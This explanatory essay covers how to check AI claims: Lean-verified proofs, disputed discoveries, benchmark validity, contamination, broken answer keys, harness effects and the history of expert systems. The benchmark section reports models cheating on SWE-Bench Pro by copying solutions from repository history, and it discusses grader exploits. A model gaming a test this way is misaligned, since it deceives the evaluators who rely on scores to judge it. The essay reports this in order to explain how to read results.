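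The claim failed on the fourth question, whether anyone already knew the result, and one email to Bloom would have revealed the mistake. GPT-5's literature search was still useful, because papers on these problems are scattered and use inconsistent terms. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that AI's most immediate value to his field was in tedious work such as searching the literature.

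Language models did solve open problems soon afterwards. By January 2026 the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops proof-checking software, had reported computer-checked proofs of previously open Erdős problems and given part of the credit to a program from the company Harmonic. Harmonic has donated money to the Lean FRO, which is therefore not a neutral judge of the program's importance. But anyone with the software can confirm that the proofs are correct, which was not possible with Weil's post. Somebody still has to search the literature to find out whether the proofs are new.

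### What a machine-checked proof settles

The software, Lean, is a programming language in which one writes out a mathematical argument so completely that a computer can check each step. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking. It starts from a few axioms and accepts only steps that follow by fixed rules. Such checking is especially valuable with language models, which write wrong arguments as fluently as right ones.

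The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Volunteers certified it a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things the volunteers had to establish.

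The volunteers began by checking the statement. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which specialists in number theory had vetted. Then dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code on their own machines without errors. Next, the volunteers had to make sure that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a different one with the same name, since a changed definition could go unnoticed in 17 million lines. They put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib and used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched it. Finally, they ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

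The last step matters because Lean has had bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that a flaw, since repaired, let Lean accept a false proof. Several checkers written independently are unlikely to all have the same flaw.

A proof that passes all these checks is about as certain as mathematics gets, but only as a proof of the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended, which is easy to get wrong. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are counting numbers, so a formula that looks right on the page can mean something else in the code. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them and the proof is trivial. The risk of such errors is small for a famous problem with a vetted statement in Mathlib, and larger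 for an obscure problem that an AI system has translated into Lean by itself.

A machine-checked proof may also be of a known result. In September 2026 Anthropic published 13 million lines of Lean in which Claude agents (copies of the model working with some independence) proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result is still evidence of Claude's abilities, since the agents finished in eleven days.

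The check also doesn't show who did the thinking. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. This is his own account, and no checker can test it. He added that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, so he can't yet fully explain the certified proof.

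### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to this problem and the same for each of six others. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the speed can become infinite. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean.

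International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages, and generated about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. Finding a proof through so many attempts is a different achievement from one program finding it directly, and few mathematicians could afford to repeat it, though the proof is no less correct.

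How much people helped OpenAI's system is in dispute. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Such a rumour is useful because it shows which problem can now be solved, and perhaps by what approach. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) adds that mathematicians already expected this prize problem to be the next one solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor, so both sides have an interest, and outsiders can't settle the matter. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's system deserves less credit, but the theorem is still proved.

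The mathematicians NPR interviewed believed that the proof was correct, though they had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. In the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean certificate doesn't cover the written proof.

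The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize. In September it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled", and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, said it was still following how well mathematicians understood the work. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the lack of an award is no sign of doubt.

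In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own Navier-Stokes paper, claiming a breakdown in a fluid with no external force acting on it. Nobody outside their team had checked it when the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it shortly after its release. A reader who sees a headline about AI and Navier-Stokes should therefore check which of the two results it refers to.

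### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 groups of related problems. To judge such a batch, readers need to know how many problems the model tried. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. If each group counts as one problem solved, the model succeeded on about 9% of them, which would be astonishing for research problems chosen at random. But OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the solved problems were among the easier ones.

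It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI could have thought of them, and suspected that the model had proposed them itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. A model that picks its own questions can pick ones it is able to answer. The results would still be useful mathematics, but weaker evidence that the model can solve problems people give it.

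OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, which would mean people gave hardly any help, but it did not release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Engadget described the breakthroughs as confirmed by an independent advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times reports that the group had advised on the release and had not endorsed the findings.

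Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first withdrawals. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the error carried over into two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the batch, but that is a minimum because hardly anyone had read the rest. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean.

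By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Most of those are probably correct, if the formal statements match the intended ones. The only evidence for the other 58% is the judgement of people who have read a few of them. Sutherland expects most to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Opinions on the quality of the work vary widely. Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era for mathematics, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Both could be right, since they may have been talking about different manuscripts.

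Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another prize problem, on Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. Until the committee releases the proof, no one else can check it, and the claim deserves little weight, whatever the company's record on the other prize problems.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

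Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so a claimed discovery there is harder to check. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude had discovered an enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A row of short repeated pieces of DNA lies next to the enzyme's gene. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

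The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that some 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme, and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed the repeats. Anthropic's staff chose the type of search and did all the laboratory experiments. The company estimates that the agents' part would have taken an expert weeks or months, which is believable for that amount of sifting, though nobody ran the comparison.

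Anthropic concedes that the enzyme was not new. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified it, and that the company claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a larger system. This claim was questioned a few days later in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), where a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said that the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denied that Claude's finding had come from the team.

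The overlap may be innocent. The DNA database was open to others, so two groups could have noticed the same pattern, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford University team had independently described a similar but distinct system. But the Copenhagen group's conversations may have reached the agents, for example through Claude's training data. Only Anthropic has the records that would show whether this happened.

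The dispute appears to be unresolved as of December 2026. Even if Anthropic is right, the discovery is at an early stage. The company published it as a preprint, before other scientists had reviewed it, and did not know what the enzyme system does. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating, but Anthropic chose which outside comments to release. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary and might turn out to be a new way to edit genes. To find out, other laboratories will have to repeat the experiments and work out what the system does.

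## Checking a test score

A benchmark score is usually better evidence than a demonstration, because every system faces the same questions and its maker usually didn't choose them. Benchmark results have lowered confidence in AI as well as raised it. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech-recognition benchmark, in 1987, showed that the best AI systems could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods, and this helped bring on the second winter. The computer-vision breakthrough of 2012 came when an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of classifying pictures.

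A test score can overstate or understate a model's ability. The test may measure something other than the ability it is named for, or its answer key may contain mistakes. The model may have seen the answers in training, or found a way to get points without doing the task. The software around the model also affects the result, and companies choose which results to publish.

### Construct validity

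*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers can't measure reasoning directly, the way they measure height, so they pick tasks that seem to need reasoning and count the right answers. If a model can also get those answers without reasoning, or fails for reasons other than poor reasoning, the score partly measures something else.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how carefully researchers deal with this problem. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each one. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0%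 of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark that borrows its questions can't show how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. They also discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, which they consider a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its score is less reliable as a measure of logical reasoning, because a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic, and a mistake in either could lead to a wrong answer.

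A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, so the review doesn't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. The experts' judgements were also somewhat subjective. Two people read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review stops in 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

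Psychologists can check a test's validity from the scores themselves, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this method to AI. Several tests of mathematics should give similar results for the same models, which is *convergent validity*. Their results should also be more similar to each other than to the results of tests of something else, which is *discriminant validity*. If the results of a mathematics test match those of a law test just as closely, the mathematics test may be measuring general ability or skill at exams rather than mathematics in particular.

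### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a real bug report in one of twelve open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change to the code. Some of the project's tests, hidden from the model, then check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else broke. The model solves the problem only if its change passes all of them.

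OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of that coding test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

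In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of solving the problem. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

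The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that the company picked because o3 had trouble with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The 16% is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 problems, but o3 consistently solved those, so it's unlikely that many of them reject correct answers.

These faults make scores understate ability. A perfect programmer who never guessed a hidden requirement would fail all 82 problems and score about 84%. The best models were already close to that score, the highest that skill alone could earn, so anyone who took the slowdown as a sign that AI programming had stalled was underclaiming.

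The same faults can also inflate a score. A model that was trained on the original repair can supply the function name the tests require. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that the project had added this parameter in a later version.

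### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. It can happen without cheating, because the questions and answers of many benchmarks are public and can end up in that data.

One sign of contamination is that a model scores lower when researchers write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite such a drop for GSM8K. Another sign is that a model can reproduce parts of the test from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, each from a different company, about the SWE-bench problems, with up to 15 turns per problem to elicit details. Each model reproduced the original repair, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

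This proves that the models had seen some of the test. It doesn't show how many points they gained from this, since a model may remember a problem it could have solved anyway. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test and stopped reporting them.

A *private test set*, whose questions the test's makers keep secret, guards against contamination. But testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company's computers, so the secrecy depends partly on trust. Some tests have both public and secret questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* explains that this exam, a set of very hard academic questions, is divided this way. If a model does much better on the public part, its developers have probably trained it on those questions, knowingly or not.

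Another remedy is to test models on new questions before those questions reach anyone's training data. A question stops being useful for this once people discuss it online, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

### Faulty questions and exploited graders

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, after which the company withdrew the recommendation. Using an automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, OpenAI judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken. Human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. Besides the two faults already seen in SWE-bench Verified, they found misleading instructions and tests that accepted incomplete repairs. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular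 AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

The best models' score on this test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a test with so many broken tasks. The engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of the tasks, was that the tests were too lax, which wouldn't stop a correct solution from passing. About 25% of the tasks had other faults. If those faults blocked correct solutions, a model could score no more than about 75% through skill alone. Either some of the tasks were less broken than the engineers thought, or the models passed them by guessing the hidden requirements, reproducing a memorized fix or cheating.

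The Decoder reports that some models cheated on SWE-Bench Pro by copying the correct solution from the project's saved history of changes, which the test had left within their reach. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its coding index for this reason. After the firm switched to another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

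Exploiting a grader differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test. A reader can't detect the exploit from the score, so someone has to look through records of what the model did, remove the shortcut, and run the test again.

Hard tests are especially prone to wrong answer keys because researchers build them by keeping only the questions that a model fails. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. It fails 95 sound questions and, unless it happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% in the draft to 34% in the final test.

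Humanity's Last Exam used such a filter. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the exam's makers automatically rejected any question that the models of the time could answer, which left about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions. Expert review then cut these to 2,500. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

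The same thing happens when models become too good for an ordinary test. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a November 2026 study of questions about pictures, counted an official answer as disputed if at most three of ten human annotators had given it. The official answer was disputed for 13% of all the questions, but for 53% of the questions that every model failed. One disputed answer was "dissecting worm", which two annotators had given.

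Wrong keys may matter less for comparing models than for judging how good they are. *From Small to Large* (2026), another November study, removed 125 suspect questions from a medical test. All twelve models' scores rose by two or three points, and their order barely changed. An AI model had picked out those questions, so doctors still need to confirm them. A December preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance looked at MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found 63 wrong keys, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is about 1% of the questions, which is enough to matter when the best models differ by only a point or two.

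Making an old test harder can also add errors. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces several faulty questions to this step. In one, about how viruses kill cells, a new "wrong" option was a defensible answer.

### Two scores for one model on one day

The *harness* is the software around a model in a test, which provides its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by Epoch AI in which changing only the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and the score of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

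The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the test's makers ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, on games they had not made public. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* depend on the harness and on the "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

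| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

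OpenAI had explained in July why this matters so much. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at that time threw away the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. With the two memory features switched on, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation. Astra did better in the adapter without any extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

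Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the same Standard harness, so the like-for-like gain was about 55 points. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The 99.9% could be compared only with the scores of models that had similar help from their makers' software.

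The higher score is still meaningful, because a person playing these games remembers her plan between moves and OpenAI's customers can use the memory features. Identical conditions can also put some models at a greater disadvantage, since a model that learned to rely on its stored reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. The Standard score is the better guide for choosing between models, and the higher score is better for judging what Astra can do at its best.

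ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that the average person solves them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, and in the adapter Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and it concedes that it was wrong. It still does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

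### Selective reporting

A company that runs twenty tests can publish the ten that went well. It can also pick the best harness and effort setting for its own model, or leave out some of the questions. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems, citing "infrastructure challenges", according to The Decoder's article on Epoch's analysis. An omission like this may be innocent, but it makes the score harder to compare with scores on the full set.

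The easiest check is to look for results the company didn't produce. Astra's lead looks less consistent in these. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra ahead of every other model in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's broad index. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra made up answers about half as often as Sol but presented its work less well.

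Outside testers make mistakes too. The Decoder reports that the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a science test when Epoch AI ran it through some hosting companies and below 40% through others, partly because some hosts cut answers short. An unexpectedly low score soon after a model's release may therefore come from a technical fault. When Epoch's scores on its own mathematics test differed from OpenAI's, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggested innocent explanations, including a different harness, more computing power and a different subset of the problems.

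Chance also produces differences in scores. If a model has probability *p* of answering each question correctly and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80% on 500 questions this is 1.8 points, so the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. At 50% on 41 questions the margin is about 15 points. A company that runs a model several times and publishes the best result can appear to lead through luck.

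In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to publish the results of any audit, the hidden requirements of the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on the cleaner questions. Readers could then judge how far to trust each test, though companies could still choose their favourite tests.

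### FrontierMath and what is left after saturation

A test is *saturated* when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, was supposed to take a long time to saturate. Specialists need hours to solve a typical problem and days to solve the hardest. The top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems.

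Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems (13%) in a single run, and eight when Epoch combined two runs. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

The test changed between these scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62% on the old version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings much the same.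 Repairs to the test therefore explain some of the rise from 13% to 97.6%, but far less than half. A fair comparison would use the older models' scores on the corrected set.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems, so its models' scores might reflect contamination. Epoch AI withholds some problems or solutions from OpenAI to check for this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would produce. These results are reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage, and Astra needs its own check.

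Two of the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch scores models on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 out of 41. At that level, a single problem decides the ranking, and whether a model solves it may depend on luck or on a remaining error in the problem. More informative measures are how much the solutions cost, how many attempts the model needed and whether it succeeds every time.

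Google introduced a new test of consistency in November. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 easy questions, with text or pictures, used to test whether a model answers each question and slight variations of it correctly every time. Even a model that is right 98% of the time would get five such variations all right only about 90% of the time. The best result so far is 92.4%, from a model by one of Google's competitors, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

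The other response to saturation is a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the Erdős problems that were open as of August. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. No answer key can leak because none exists, and Lean makes grading errors unlikely. Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The same model scored 97.6% on another test of advanced mathematics, so neither score is the percentage of mathematics it can do. The 3% also depends on the budget. OpenAI spent far more than $300 on the Navier-Stokes problem.

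### When many tests fall at once

Scores also rose quickly on tests other than FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 8.3% at the test's launch in January 2025 to 48.4% in February 2026. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

No single flaw explains all of these gains. Leaked answers may have helped on the programming tests, but they can't easily explain success in unpublished games. A better harness doesn't explain Astra's gain over Sol, because both ran in the same Standard harness. When scores rise on tests with different weaknesses, the simplest explanation is that the models have become much better at a wide range of problems.

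How quickly models master a test is harder to interpret. Test makers choose questions just beyond the reach of current models, and Humanity's Last Exam did so automatically, so the first scores were bound to be low. If the questions are similar in difficulty, a modest improvement in a model can raise its score from 5% to 95%. Such a jump may reflect that similarity as much as the model's progress. Developers also work hardest on the tests that get the most attention.

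The tests also vary less than their subjects suggest. In a May 2026 newsletter summarised by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham argues that a new reasoning test must lack at least one of four familiar features: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who do better than the machine. FrontierMath Erdős lacks the last, since no person has solved its problems either.

ARC-AGI-3 and the programming tests go beyond short written questions, but their tasks are still self-contained and graded by a computer. Much paid work is neither. An employee may have to find out what the customer wants, notice that the instructions are mistaken, or produce something whose quality only becomes clear months later. Success on many gradable tests makes it more likely that a model can do such work, but confirming that it can requires a trial in the workplace.

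## Checking whether a system does useful work reliably

Some expert systems, the rule-based programs of the second wave, did difficult work well and still disappointed. One of the best known, R1, handled orders for a computer maker every day. Another, MYCIN, did at least as well as specialists in a fair test but never went into regular use.

### R1 and MYCIN

Senator notes that an expert system's inference engine can link rules in two directions. In *forward chaining*, it starts from the known facts, finds a rule whose "if" part they satisfy, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts and repeats the process. In *backward chaining*, it starts from a possible conclusion, finds the rules that would establish it and checks their conditions, prompting the user for anything it can't work out.

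John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon, one of the speakers on the 1984 panel, wrote R1 in the late 1970s for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital built each minicomputer to order from a large catalogue of parts, and its staff had to check every order for missing cables and parts that didn't fit together. R1 worked forwards from the order, adding what was missing and assigning each part a place in the cabinets. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with an accuracy usually given as 95% to 98%.

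Estimates of what R1 saved Digital range from $25 million to $40 million a year. They seem to have come from the company, so the sum is uncertain. But Digital relied on the program for years and kept paying people to improve it, which is better evidence of its value than the estimates.

MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as that a certain organism had caused an infection. It looked up the rules that could lead to that conclusion and prompted the doctor for the facts they required. One rule gave evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism was *Bacteroides* if the patient had a primary blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the organism had probably entered through the gut. If another rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.4, MYCIN closed 40% of the remaining gap to certainty, giving a combined strength of 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

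Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. For ten patients with meningitis, they collected treatment plans from MYCIN, five specialists at Stanford, three less senior people and the patients' own records. Eight outside experts judged the plans without knowing who or what had written them. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable in 65% of ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists. MYCIN and each specialist received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two. The safe conclusion is that it did about as well as a specialist on this one disease.

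No hospital adopted it for routine care. A session could take half an hour, most of which the doctor spent typing in facts about the patient, and the program ran on a large shared computer with no link to the hospital's records. Nobody knew who would be legally responsible if it gave bad advice. The blinded test covered only the quality of the advice, so it couldn't have revealed any of these problems.

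### Why expert systems lost favour

Expert systems lost favour partly because they were brittle. In 1984 John McCarthy gave an example from MYCIN, a medical expert system. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration first. McCarthy added that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too. So MYCIN could be useful, but it could also be dangerous if the user didn't already understand the case.

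They were also expensive to maintain. R1 had grown to 6,200 rules by 1987, when Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that about half of them changed every year. R1 still performed well, but it was getting harder to change. Judging the program by its first year would have left out most of its cost.

Senator adds a reason unrelated to the quality of the programs: they often covered only a small part of a professional's work. Solving medical diagnosis didn't help doctors much, because they spend little of their time on it. R1 did better, probably because checking an order was a complete step in Digital's business, and the program could take over nearly all of it.

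Many expert systems did their narrow jobs, so saying that they simply failed would understate what they achieved. In 1989 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence started a conference that accepted only systems already in use, and it had 30 papers in its first year. But expert systems fell short of the hope that rules could capture expertise in general, at a price most companies would pay.

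### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent and never corrected. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Someone watching a five-step demonstration would hardly notice the difference between the two. Making errors ten times rarer also lets a system complete tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success, since 1,000 steps at 99.9% again give about 37%.

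These assumptions don't hold in real work, and systems often do better than they imply. A programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it. If it fixes nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. Errors also tend to cluster, and a system that makes most of its mistakes on a few hard tasks will complete more of the others than the calculation predicts. But an early mistake that nobody notices can spoil all the work that follows.

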